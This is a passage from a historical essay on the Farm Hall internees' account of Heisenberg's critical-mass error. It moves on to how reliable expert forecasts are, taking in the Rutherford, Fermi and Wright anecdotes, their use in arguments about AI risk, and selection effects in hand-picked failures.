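This history makes nearly everything the internees said afterwards about their motives less reliable. Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker had discussed the matter for months in the same house, so their agreement in the 1950s that they had been reluctant is not independent testimony. Some of what the internees said on the first evening is also doubtful. After the nine o'clock bulletin, Heisenberg remarked that at the bottom of his heart he had been "really glad" to be working on an engine and not a bomb. He may have meant it, but the group had already begun to explain its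 conduct.

Historians disagree about how deliberate the *Lesart* was. Amand Lucas, in Europhysics News, calls it a conscious and self-serving attempt to revise history, while Dahn thinks it arose as the men, shaken and emotional, went over what they had done. The answer affects how we judge the men more than how far we trust their testimony, since a sincere but mistaken memory misleads a historian as much as a lie does.

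### Motive

Gottstein cites a suggestion by Hans Bethe, reported in a book by the Russian physicist Eugen Feinberg, that perhaps Heisenberg did not want to know the critical mass. This would explain why Heisenberg stopped one step short of a figure he could have calculated in his report for Army Ordnance. Gottstein agrees, and adds that Heisenberg was relieved not to have to choose between building a bomb for Hitler and risking his life by refusing.

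A report on reactors would probably have stopped at the same place whatever its author felt about bombs. And if Heisenberg preferred not to think about nuclear explosives, it is strange that he described their force to senior officials in 1942, when he could have talked only about reactors. He may have had mixed feelings. But the gap in the papers could be due to either a reluctance to know or a lack of interest, and no document found so far shows which.

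Powers makes a much stronger claim, that Heisenberg knew more than he told the authorities or his colleagues and exaggerated the difficulties to stop a bomb from being built. In a passage that Meyer and Schwarz quote, Powers wrote that Heisenberg did not just stand aside and let the project die, but "killed it." Powers's best evidence dates from the war, so the *Lesart* cannot have influenced it. The physicist Fritz Houtermans sent a message to the United States through a refugee, Fritz Reiche, saying that many German physicists were working on a bomb but that Heisenberg was trying to delay it.

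Peierls was not persuaded. Houtermans was not part of the project, and the first half of his message was misleading because there was no work on a bomb to delay. Heisenberg certainly kept saying that a bomb was too difficult for wartime Germany, but Peierls thought Heisenberg believed this and was right. Powers had argued that German scientists could have tested a bomb in 1943, because they started in 1939 and the Manhattan Project started only in 1942. Peierls replied that this left out the preliminary research in Britain and America, and that the Germans had really started at most six months earlier.

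What Heisenberg said at Farm Hall is also hard to reconcile with Powers's theory. If he had been hiding how feasible a bomb was, the news of one should not have surprised him so much, yet Peierls thinks Heisenberg was the last man in the house to accept it. Late that night he was alone with Hahn, who had just said how thankful he was that they had failed. If Heisenberg had secretly prevented a German bomb, he could hardly have found a better moment to say so, but he said that he had never done the calculation.

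Heisenberg did not later claim to have been a saboteur. According to Gottstein, he told Jungk in a letter that he did not want readers to think he had resisted Hitler, but Jungk left this out when he printed the complimentary part of the letter in the Danish edition of his book. However, Peierls notes that Heisenberg never publicly repudiated the sabotage story.

### Concealment

Meyer and Schwarz believe that Heisenberg knew on 6 August that a bomb needed only kilograms of fissile material, and deliberately gave an estimate that was much too large. When Goudsmit interrogated him in May 1945, he had let Heisenberg think that the Americans had made no effort in this direction. Heisenberg therefore supposed that German research was ahead and, in their view, hoped to use it as a "bargaining chip" with the Allies, so he went back to the prewar guess to avoid giving anything away. The theory does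 not depend entirely on his suspecting microphones, because Major Rittner was at the dinner table. It also fits Heisenberg's remark on 7 August that if the Americans had not got as far with the "engine" as the Germans had, there was "a possibility of making money".

That remark, however, shows only that he hoped to sell knowledge of reactors. Meyer and Schwarz acknowledge other evidence against their view. A month earlier Diebner had wondered aloud whether the house had microphones, and Heisenberg had laughed and said that the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods". Heisenberg later told his wife that he had been joking for anyone who might be listening, so the exchange proves little either way. But Frank, who wrote the introduction to the published reports, concluded that the internees had made no effort to feed information to eavesdroppers.

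The theory has most trouble explaining the conversation after the bulletin. By then the Americans plainly had a bomb, so Heisenberg had no reason to hide how much uranium it took, yet in private he still reasoned his way to a ton. Meyer and Schwarz answer that he was using a simple picture to explain the explosion to a chemist, but someone simplifying would not normally finish with an answer he knew to be wildly wrong. Meyer and Schwarz themselves found no theory of a bomb in his report, so if he was concealing anything, it was probably no more than a rough figure.

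### Forgetting

Gottstein does not rule out this elaborate scenario but prefers a simpler one, in which Heisenberg had by 1945 forgotten his estimate of the critical mass, or at least could not immediately recall it. He had only ever made a rough estimate, and since 1942 he had worked on reactors, cosmic rays, elementary particles and philosophy, and had been happy not to think about weapons.

The publishing record makes this believable. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation in German journals during the war, when Heisenberg also produced a book from a 1942 symposium on cosmic rays. Gottstein writes as Heisenberg's defender, but his explanation is slightly more credible because forgetting is not an especially flattering excuse.

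Meyer thought it impossible that Heisenberg could forget even the order of magnitude of a constant as fundamental as the critical mass. But Heisenberg may not have thought of it as fundamental if he had never derived it. A better objection to the idea that he forgot is that a forgotten number usually comes back when somebody repeats it. Hahn, an old colleague, reminded Heisenberg of the figure "50 kilograms" at dinner, yet Heisenberg was still talking of a ton late that night.

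### What the documents favour and what follows for trusting insiders

When the Farm Hall reports came out, some readers thought they had settled the argument. Perutz wrote in *War on Heisenberg* in 1993 that the reports finally answered whether the Germans had made no bomb because they wouldn't or because they couldn't. Nearly thirty years later, Dahn denies that the reports are a "smoking gun" and finds quotations in them to support almost any view of what the internees had intended. Powers and Rose both claimed that the reports supported them, and neither conceded much when they debated in Washington in 2002.

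Dahn's caution applies more to what Heisenberg wanted than to what he knew. A man can misreport his motives without anyone noticing, but Heisenberg made his mistakes about the critical mass aloud, in front of witnesses, and corrected them a week later. The explanation for them that the documents best support is neglect. He did not know the critical mass because he had never tried to work it out, and this largely explains his confusion on 6 August. He may also have forgotten the wartime figure in kilograms. The evidence for sabotage and for concealment is poor, and his lecture of 14 August rules out general incompetence. The documents do not show whether reluctance contributed to the neglect, or whether the wartime figure was based on any reasoning.

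The dispute matters to anyone who relies on insiders, because a precaution against one of these causes may be useless against another. If Heisenberg was incompetent, his listeners needed a better physicist. If he was hiding what he knew, a better physicist from the same group might have hidden it too, and his listeners would have done better to watch what the Germans did. Peierls did this from Britain early in the war by checking the lists of physics lecturers that a German journal published each semester. He found nearly all the lecturers in their usual posts, teaching their usual subjects, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme.

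Motive is harder to guard against than stale memory. Someone who would rather not know the answer can honestly say that he has none, so the question has to go to a person who wants it answered, or at least has a different stake in the result. Agreement among several insiders is no safeguard if they have already settled on a version together. Stale memory can be corrected by finding out when the insider last looked at the matter and going back to what he or his colleagues wrote then. In August 1945 the Army Ordnance report of 1942 would have been a better guide to the critical mass than Heisenberg was.

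If an expert is wrong through neglect, a second opinion helps only if the second expert has done the calculation. Everyone in the German project could have told an official that a bomb was out of reach, but none of them would have had a calculation of the critical mass to show him. The official would have had to ask how they knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and he could have asked that without being a physicist. When Hahn, a chemist, asked Heisenberg whether the Americans would really need as much as 30 kilograms, Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked it out.

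## What the group thought other countries could do

Heisenberg could have calculated the critical mass at his desk. Whether the Americans could build a bomb was harder to judge, because that depended on factories, budgets and decisions in a country he had last visited in the summer of 1939. He and his colleagues mostly got it wrong, and they were still wrong about parts of it after Hiroshima.

The table lists the group's main judgements. The first comes from Gottstein and the second from German History in Documents and Images. The others come from *Operation Epsilon* (Rittner, 1945), including the 1944 answer, which Heisenberg recalled on the evening of 6 August.

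| When | Who | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Heisenberg | A bomb was beyond Germany's wartime means, and probably beyond its enemies' | Probably right about Germany, wrong about the United States |
| June 1942 | The researchers, to Speer | Germany would need at least three to five years | Nobody put it to the test |
| About mid-1944 | Heisenberg, to a Foreign Office contact | "No", the Americans could not soon drop a uranium bomb on Dresden | Right for 1944 |
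| 21 July 1945 | Bagge | The Allies had spent three months mainly copying German experiments | The Americans had tested a bomb five days earlier |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | Hahn | A bomb had seemed twenty years away | Wrong |
| The same dinner | Heisenberg | The announcement was a bluff | Wrong, as he learned at nine o'clock |
| 6 August 1945, at night | Wirtz and von Weizsäcker | The Soviet Union would need at least ten years | It took four |

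Heisenberg gave two accounts of what he had said in 1944 that seem to conflict. He first recalled answering "No", with "complete conviction", when asked about a bomb falling on Dresden. The next day he told Wirtz and von Weizsäcker that a senior SS official had asked him in July 1944 whether the Americans could produce a bomb, and that he had called it "absolutely possible" because they worked better and faster. These may have been two conversations, and the answers need not conflict, since the Americans could have been capable of producing a bomb without being about to drop one on Dresden. But the "No" deserves more trust, because he volunteered it when it made him look foolish and it fits his disbelief at dinner.

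*Interview mit Werner Heisenberg* records a third version, which Heisenberg gave Ermenc in 1967. In it, Field Marshal Milch asked at the 1942 meeting how long the Americans would take. The physicists replied that the Americans could not have a reactor before the end of 1942 or a bomb before the summer of 1944. Heisenberg said the physicists had deliberately named early dates so that they would have given warning if a bomb did fall, and that among themselves they expected it to take three or four years.

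These would have been excellent forecasts. The first American reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bomb test came just over three years after the meeting. But Heisenberg already knew those dates when he spoke to Ermenc. If he had warned a field marshal about an American bomb, he had strong reason to say so at Farm Hall, yet nobody mentions such a warning in Rittner's report on 6 and 7 August. It is also hard to see why he would have refused to believe in the bomb when it came if he had expected it in 1945 or 1946.

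There is better evidence that the group thought they were ahead. On 15 June Heisenberg told Rittner that the captured papers did not show how far the German experiments had got, and begged to meet British and American scientists to tell them about the latest theories. When Bagge said in July that the Allies were imitating those experiments, Korsching doubted that they had got even that far and thought they had spent the time studying the secret German documents.

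The bluff theory let them keep this belief for a few more hours. According to Rittner, the group suspected a trick to make Japan surrender. This differs slightly from Heisenberg's idea that an amateur was bluffing.

### Their own means as the measure

At dinner Wirtz said that Germany "only had one man working on" one method of isotope separation, while the Americans might have had ten thousand. Harteck said that the chemical work he had wanted would have needed a hundred people, "and that was impossible". Scientists used to such limits would not easily have imagined a project like the American one, which employed more than a hundred thousand people.

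Heisenberg understood what a bomb would require but could not believe that anyone had done it. He said he did not believe a word of the news, then added that the Americans must have spent the whole of their £500 million on separating isotopes, "and then it's possible".

The small size of the German project also made the technical problems look harder than they were. Heisenberg told Ermenc that there were so few groups that "we never did an experiment twice". Walther Bothe got a wrong figure when he measured how graphite would behave in a reactor. Nobody repeated the measurement, so the Germans ruled out graphite and depended on heavy water, which was scarce. The Americans built their first reactor with graphite. A reactor seemed hard to build partly because the Germans had too few people, and that part of the difficulty was no evidence of what other countries could do.

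They may have attributed their own reasoning to the Americans as well. Heisenberg recalled thinking there was a "fifty-fifty chance" that the Americans, like the Germans, would decide a bomb could not be ready in time and postpone it until after the war. He also said he had always expected the war to end sooner than it did. Two countries could agree on how long a bomb would take and still choose differently if one was planning for a longer war. Even odds would have been a fairly cautious estimate, but they are hard to reconcile with the "complete conviction" of 1944.

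Heisenberg's wife, Elisabeth, wrote in a 1980 book cited by Gottstein that he tortured himself with the thought that the United States, with its greater industrial capacity, might one day use atomic bombs on Germany. But in October 1941 he wrote to a friend that the idea of using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was imagination run wild, except perhaps in the distant future. The letter is stronger evidence because he wrote it at the time. If both are accurate, he knew that America had far greater resources but did not ask how much sooner those resources might produce a bomb.

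This pessimism extended beyond Germany. When Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, Bohr, who also had no bomb project to judge by, still thought the technical difficulties insurmountable.

### What they could have known about the Allies

The group did have some early signs of American interest. Two American collaborators had sent Hahn scientific papers until 1940, and he could see from them that the Americans were interested in fission. That year an acquaintance wrote to von Weizsäcker that he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Von Weizsäcker did not think much of the man, but said at Farm Hall that "the fact that he was being used" showed that the Americans were working on it.

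On the night of 6 August Hahn remarked that American journals had published no work on fission since January 1940. This silence could have been a clue. According to Gottstein, the physicist Eugen Feinberg told von Weizsäcker in 1987 that someone in the Soviet Union had checked the American journals late in the war and found that every American physicist thought capable of working on a bomb had stopped publishing. This suggested that they were all busy with secret work. Peierls had used the same kind of evidence when he studied German lecture lists. The recordings don't show that Hahn or his colleagues had drawn such a conclusion before Hiroshima, and Hahn may have seen the gap as significant only afterwards.

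German intelligence seems to have told them little. On 7 August Gerlach and Heisenberg said they were surprised to have known nothing of the American preparations. Heisenberg added that, according to someone at the Foreign Office, most of Germany's agents in Spain had stayed there to work for the other side.

In May 1945 Goudsmit misled the group by telling Heisenberg that American physicists had had other things to do during the war. "GOUDSMIT led us up the garden path," Bagge said after the nine o'clock bulletin, and Heisenberg agreed that Goudsmit had done it very cleverly. Later that night Heisenberg complained to Hahn that Goudsmit might at least have told them that the American experiments were further advanced.

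Goudsmit's answer helps explain why the group was so confident in June and July, but it cannot explain Heisenberg's view in 1941 or his "No" in 1944. Goudsmit probably found it easy to deceive men who already thought they were ahead.

Von Weizsäcker had noticed that the Allied interrogators showed a good deal of interest in isotope separation and little in anything else. At dinner he used this to argue that, if the Americans had a bomb, they had probably made it with separated uranium. He had known for weeks what the interrogators were asking about, but there is no sign that he had thought about what it implied until he heard the news.

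### Why nobody asked for more

The German physicists could not know how fast a large project would move, because they had never asked for one. Late on 6 August, Bagge explained why they had not, saying that all the physicists "would have had their heads cut off" if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men. Diebner added that officials wanted only immediate results.

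Heisenberg gave Ermenc a similar account. He said the consequences for the physicists could have been "extremely disagreeable" if thousands of people had worked on a bomb and produced nothing. He confirmed that he and von Weizsäcker had asked for so little money that Speer and other officials thought the work could not be important. He said they did this intentionally, because they wanted only enough for a reactor.

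The part about intention resembles the *Lesart* and needs the same caution. The part about fear is more credible, because Bagge, who rejected the *Lesart*, also spoke of fear. He did not blame the government alone, and said that Speer was not at fault because none of the scientists in the house had "forced the thing through".

The physicists expected slow progress, so they asked for little, and the small project they got then made slow progress. "We must take off our hats to these people," Bagge said of the Americans, for having the courage to risk so many millions. How soon a country can build a new weapon depends partly on how much it is prepared to lose if the attempt fails, and the group's estimates left this out.

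### What they got right

The advice to Speer was probably sound. Bernstein and Cassidy think that the physicists dismissed a German wartime bomb partly for good economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some of the technical difficulties. The economic reasons alone would probably have been enough to rule it out. In their memorandum of 8 August, the internees wrote that the project had hardly ever involved more than a few hundred people.

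Von Weizsäcker briefly disagreed. He said that if Germany had started early enough, it might with luck have finished in the winter before the Americans did in the summer of 1945. Shortly afterwards he said that a German effort on the American scale would certainly have failed, because the Allies would have destroyed the factories. His second view was better, since German bombers could not reach American factories, while the Allies had already attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant on which the Germans relied.

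Allied intelligence came to a similar view. In an unsent draft letter to Heisenberg, Bohr wrote that by the time he reached Britain in the autumn of 1943 it was "quite clear" from intelligence reports that Germany could not carry out such a large undertaking before the end of the war. Bohr wrote this at least a decade after the war, and the intelligence may have shown only that Germany was not trying. But the Allies had no wish to make excuses for German physicists, so their agreement carries some weight.

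The group's mistake was to assume that because Germany could not build a bomb, other countries could not either. Germany's case showed only that a bomb was very hard to build with a few hundred people, under air attack and with a government that wanted quick results. It did not show what a country with far more industry, no air raids and a willingness to gamble could do. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg thought in 1941 that Germany's enemies "probably" could not build a bomb, and by 1944 he was completely convinced that they would not have one soon. He had little reason to be more certain, since he had learned almost nothing about the American effort in the meantime.

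### What the news of Hiroshima changed

The bulletin was an existence proof, since it showed that a bomb was possible without showing how to make one. Within minutes of hearing it, the physicists were arguing about how the Americans had done it. Harteck thought they had separated the isotopes with a vast number of mass spectrographs, which sort atoms by mass. Wirtz favoured diffusion and offered to bet on it. Both were partly right, since the Americans had used both approaches.

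The group already knew of these ideas. Wirtz had suggested diffusion at dinner, and Harteck had pointed out that a reactor offered another route. When Heisenberg said that the Americans must have used a method the group did not know, Wirtz corrected him: "None which we tried out." The news changed what they thought was practical. Harteck could never have proposed so many machines to a German ministry, but once he knew that somebody had succeeded, he could ask how large an effort would have made the method work. He told the others that nobody could blame the Germans if the Americans had done it this way, "but if they have done it through a trick, that would annoy me."

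From the bulletin, the group learned that a bomb existed and got some idea of the scale of the American project. Heisenberg accepted Harteck's suggestion partly because he had heard that 180,000 people had worked on the bomb. It is therefore impossible to say how far the group would have got if they had known only that a bomb existed. Eight days after the bulletin, Heisenberg presented a correct theory of the bomb in his lecture.

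The group mostly changed their minds only where the news directly contradicted them. They still thought they might be ahead on reactors. On 7 August von Weizsäcker read in a newspaper that the Allies could not control the energy, and concluded that the Allies had no reactor, though they had had one for more than two and a half years. On the same day Harteck guessed that the next bomb would be ready "in a few months". The Americans dropped it on Nagasaki two days later, using plutonium made in reactors.

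The group disagreed about the Soviet Union. Heisenberg thought that Soviet physicists could build a bomb too, and named Lev Landau, who had worked with him in Leipzig. Hahn replied that the Americans and British were far better at isotope separation. Wirtz and von Weizsäcker, talking in their room, thought the Soviet Union would need at least ten years. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project.

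## What one famous error can show about experts

Heisenberg's disbelief at Farm Hall is one of a few stories writers use to show that experts misjudge new technology. Three others often appear together. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he ran the first reactor. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

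Several writers have used these stories to argue about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued from them in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that a decisive advance can look decades away even to the people about to make it. The philosopher Toby Ord used them in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, where he wrote that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we should be sceptical of the technology but should not "bet our lives against it". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has drawn on the same cases. In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird agreed with much of what these writers concluded, but examined their cases one by one and found them weaker than they looked. Several readers thought he was too generous to the experts.

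### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford spoke at a British Association meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The year before, two of his Cambridge colleagues had split lithium nuclei with a proton beam, and newspapers had promised boundless energy. He wanted to discourage such talk, but reports of his words differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in *Nature*, reports that he called hopes of power from this source "the merest moonshine". *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a cable in New Zealand's Evening Star, went further and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

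*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he dismissed the idea only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography has him adding that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The first claim was right, since nobody in 1933 had the means. The second, if he made it, was wrong, though nuclear power stations did not supply electricity until the 1950s.

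The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, because Rutherford was talking about proton beams. Only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than it released. He was also less dogmatic than the quotation suggests. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if somebody could produce slow ones in quantity with little energy.

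Rutherford may not have been candid in 1933. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was deliberately hiding the prospect of a weapon. Ord mentions this in a footnote and says that such concealment would still show that the public assertions of leading authorities are not to be trusted. Aird replies that it would show this only where experts have a reason to hide what they think. But the evidence for concealment is thin. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford's remark to Hankey was more than idle chatter.

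Ord writes that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning", but acknowledges in a footnote that the timing is disputed. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) gives no exact day. He recalls reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking it over as he walked around London. While crossing a street, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

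Aird thought Rutherford's mistake was less surprising because his own remark had prompted the discovery. One reader replied that this made matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that he would provoke Szilard. If confident denials regularly provoked people into disproving them, the reader argued, experts would be least reliable where they were most certain. Aird conceded part of this argument.

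Both of them give Szilard's idea more credit than it deserved by 1938. He did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later tested indium. On 21 December 1938, five years after Rutherford's speech, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make it work. He changed his mind because of a discovery that neither he nor Rutherford had predicted, when Hahn and Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin that same month.

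### Fermi's ten percent

The story about Fermi also comes from Szilard, who told it some twenty years later. Early in 1939, after hearing about fission, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and the two of them went to ask Fermi why. He said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

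Aird points out that one event cannot refute a forecast of ten percent. To find out whether Fermi was well calibrated, we would need many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Aird sees the episode mainly as a failure of communication, since most people who hear "remote possibility" would imagine a chance much smaller than ten percent.

Before the war was far advanced, the British scientific adviser Henry Tizard put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. Someone who had given even odds on both a bomb and a chain reaction would have assigned the bomb 50,000 times Tizard's probability, but the chain reaction only five times Fermi's. The success of both therefore counts heavily against Tizard's judgement and only slightly against Fermi's. Despite Tizard's odds, the British had his committee look into a bomb because the danger seemed too great to ignore.

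One objection readers made to Aird's defence of Fermi was that a sound forecast that leaves the wrong impression is hardly better than a bad one for anybody who has to act. Aird answered that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did. This works only if the expert is willing to give one, and Aird accepted that experts on AI often have reasons not to.

The other objection was that even ten percent showed how little Fermi knew less than four years before he ran a reactor. That is true, but he did not stay ignorant for long. He had thought of the possibility independently and set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn saw them in a single afternoon, and Fermi's experiment also found them. Fermi was about to test his guess of ten percent when he made it, whereas Heisenberg left his guess about the critical mass untested for years.

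*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still uses the story. It asks what physical argument Fermi had for saying "Nuts!", which is a fair question because Szilard records none. But the page also says that Fermi wanted to publish the idea and "lost that argument". According to Szilard, Fermi at first gave way to the majority, then insisted on publication after a French group published its results. The head of Columbia University's physics department decided in Fermi's favour, and the papers appeared in April 1939.

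### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wright's prediction of fifty years is the most striking of the three and the least well documented. The usual source is a 1908 speech in France, in which he confessed that he had said it to his brother Orville in 1901. Aird suggests that Wright might have invented the remark to make the achievement sound greater, misremembered it, or said it once in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A reader objected that Aird had only speculated and had no evidence against the story. In any case, the remark was private, so it is poor evidence about experts' public forecasts.

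There is some evidence that Wright was improving the story. In a version on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he adds that ever since 1901 he had "distrusted myself and avoided all predictions". But on 1 January 1908 he told an engineer friend that he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1908). This does not show that he made up the fifty years, but his claim to have avoided all predictions was not strictly accurate.

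Wilbur Wright's letter is better evidence about insiders than his speech, because he wrote it at the time and plainly meant it. He based the forecast on how little French aircraft had improved between 1906 and 1907. Twelve days after the letter, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, Henri Farman won a French prize for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre. The Wrights had already flown much farther, so Wilbur could have replied that Farman's flight was not yet a solution. But in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. By then Wilbur had been demonstrating his own machine in France, so it is hard to say how independent the French success was.

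Wright probably underestimated his rivals, as the German physicists did theirs. According to the same letter, however, three aviators working in France had predicted two years earlier that somebody there would surpass the Wrights within three months. They were insiders too, but they overestimated how fast work in France would progress.

### Insiders who expected too much

Frisch and Peierls also erred on the optimistic side. Their memorandum of March 1940 put the critical mass of uranium-235 at less than a kilogram, when it is tens of kilograms. Frisch had used a French measurement that made uranium-235 seem much easier to split than it is. He said in a 1967 interview that he had deliberately picked a high value for this. If so, the result was closer to a lower limit than a best estimate.

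Frisch and Peierls made a large error, but it did not affect the decision that depended on their estimate. Whether a bomb took one kilogram or fifty, an aircraft could carry it and a rich country could consider making the material. Heisenberg's estimate of a ton would have been a reason to give up. Someone assessing an expert's estimate therefore needs to know both how wrong it was and how wrong it could have been without changing the decision. Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers if asked the same questions, and that the only unusual thing he and Frisch had done was to ask them.

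Early AI researchers were too optimistic about their own field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from able to. He and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon had inside knowledge, because he had worked on these programs himself. He seems to have assumed that the remaining problems could be solved as quickly as the first ones.

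Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still employing and training radiologists. Hinton was an insider to neural networks but not to radiology. His advice about training doctors depended on his forecast of what the software could do, but also on what else radiologists do and how hospitals and regulators would respond. Heisenberg was in a similar position when he judged the American project.

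Anecdotes about Simon and Hinton suggest that insiders exaggerate what their field can do, while equally good ones about Rutherford and Wright suggest that insiders underestimate it.

### Forty years of opinion on atomic energy

A fairer test would start with a question, collect what experts said about it and only then look at who was right. Badash and colleagues come close to this for atomic energy. They set out to document discussion of it from about 1900 to the discovery of fission, so they include people who were right as well as those who were wrong. The sample is still not random, because eminent and quotable people were more likely to leave a record.

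Experts disagreed throughout about the prospects for atomic energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably gain control of atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps after a century. Robert Millikan, an American Nobel laureate, thought the creator had built in some "foolproof elements" and that nobody could do the planet serious damage. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought people would eventually control atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the moon.

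The last years before fission are the most useful, because by then physicists knew about the neutron. Badash and colleagues report the public views of fourteen people from 1933 to 1938. Roughly eight were sceptical, including Rutherford, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Five were hopeful or open-minded, and one doubted the current methods but was hopeful about another. A policymaker who followed the majority, or the most famous names, would have been misled, but one who asked around would have learned that the question was open.

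Some optimists about atomic energy were right for poor reasons. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put his faith in particle accelerators, but scientists released atomic energy another way. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau gave perhaps the best answer, in 1934. He thought that charged particles would not work, but that if somebody found a reaction that was set off by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". He gave no date or probability, but he named the discovery that ought to change people's minds. Anyone who remembered his answer in 1939 would have known what the news of fission meant.

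### How many errors a good profession would produce

Even a profession with excellent judgement makes striking mistakes. If its members make 1,000 forecasts, each with 95 percent confidence, and are perfectly calibrated, about 50 of the forecasts will still be wrong. If only one in ten of those errors concerns something important enough to be remembered, the profession will have about five famous errors.

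Now suppose a second profession is badly overconfident. Its members also claim 95 percent confidence in 1,000 forecasts, but only 70 percent come true, so 300 fail and perhaps 30 of those failures become famous. A writer looking for four good examples will find them in either profession, so readers who see only those four cannot tell which profession they came from.

The result would be very different if the writer had drawn four forecasts at random and all four had failed. The chance of that is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, in the calibrated profession and 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 120, in the overconfident one. Four failures in a random sample would therefore favour overconfidence by a factor of about 1,300, while four failures that somebody went looking for hardly favour it at all. Aird makes the same point in a footnote, guessing that Ord and Yudkowsky would have been almost as likely to find their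 cases if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if they were right 1 percent of the time.

This is a selection effect, and it can distort the direction of the errors as well as their number. If all 1,000 forecasts were that something would not happen, all 50 failures would be underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias. People also remember these failures more easily, because the thing that was ruled out, such as a bomb or an aeroplane, gets built. When an expert wrongly predicts that something will happen, there is usually nothing to remind people of the forecast, so they forget it unless the expert was famous.

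Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all used the same few cases. He thought they had probably influenced one another, but suggested that clear failures might also be hard to find. One reader replied that the cases were probably no more flawed than the average twentieth-century prediction, and that anyone who wants to excuse a failed forecast can find a reason not to count it. This is a good objection to judging forecasts one at a time. The remedy is to decide which forecasts count before looking at the results, which neither side had done.

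Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances at the research group AI Impacts, offered a better defence of the anecdotes. Even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2 percent of them did. The figure depends on who draws up the list of 100 and on what counts as surprise, but finding more cases could only raise it.

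Ord needs only a minimum for his main claim, that experts' denials are not reliable enough to bet our lives on. This would be true even of the calibrated profession, which is wrong 50 times in 1,000. Rabi made the same point to Fermi about a ten percent chance. The anecdotes give much less support to the stronger claim that experts usually underestimate new technology, and that whatever they call distant is therefore probably near. To support that, someone would have to count the times when experts called a technology distant and were right.

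## When expert judgement is reliable, and what fast change does to it

Hand-picked errors cannot show how often experts are right, so psychologists have tried to find out by collecting judgements first and checking them afterwards. For decades, some researchers kept finding experts who did worse than a simple formula, while others kept finding experts whose snap judgements were remarkably good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of this apparent conflict to the choice of subjects. Researchers who found poor judgement had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found good judgement had mostly studied people in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

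### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was convinced he could tell who would do well, and stayed convinced even though results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and rarely needed another. When the two compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

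Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that an expert's quick judgement deserves trust only if the expert works in surroundings regular enough to offer reliable cues and has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, from signs that in some cases had not yet reached the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects public information.

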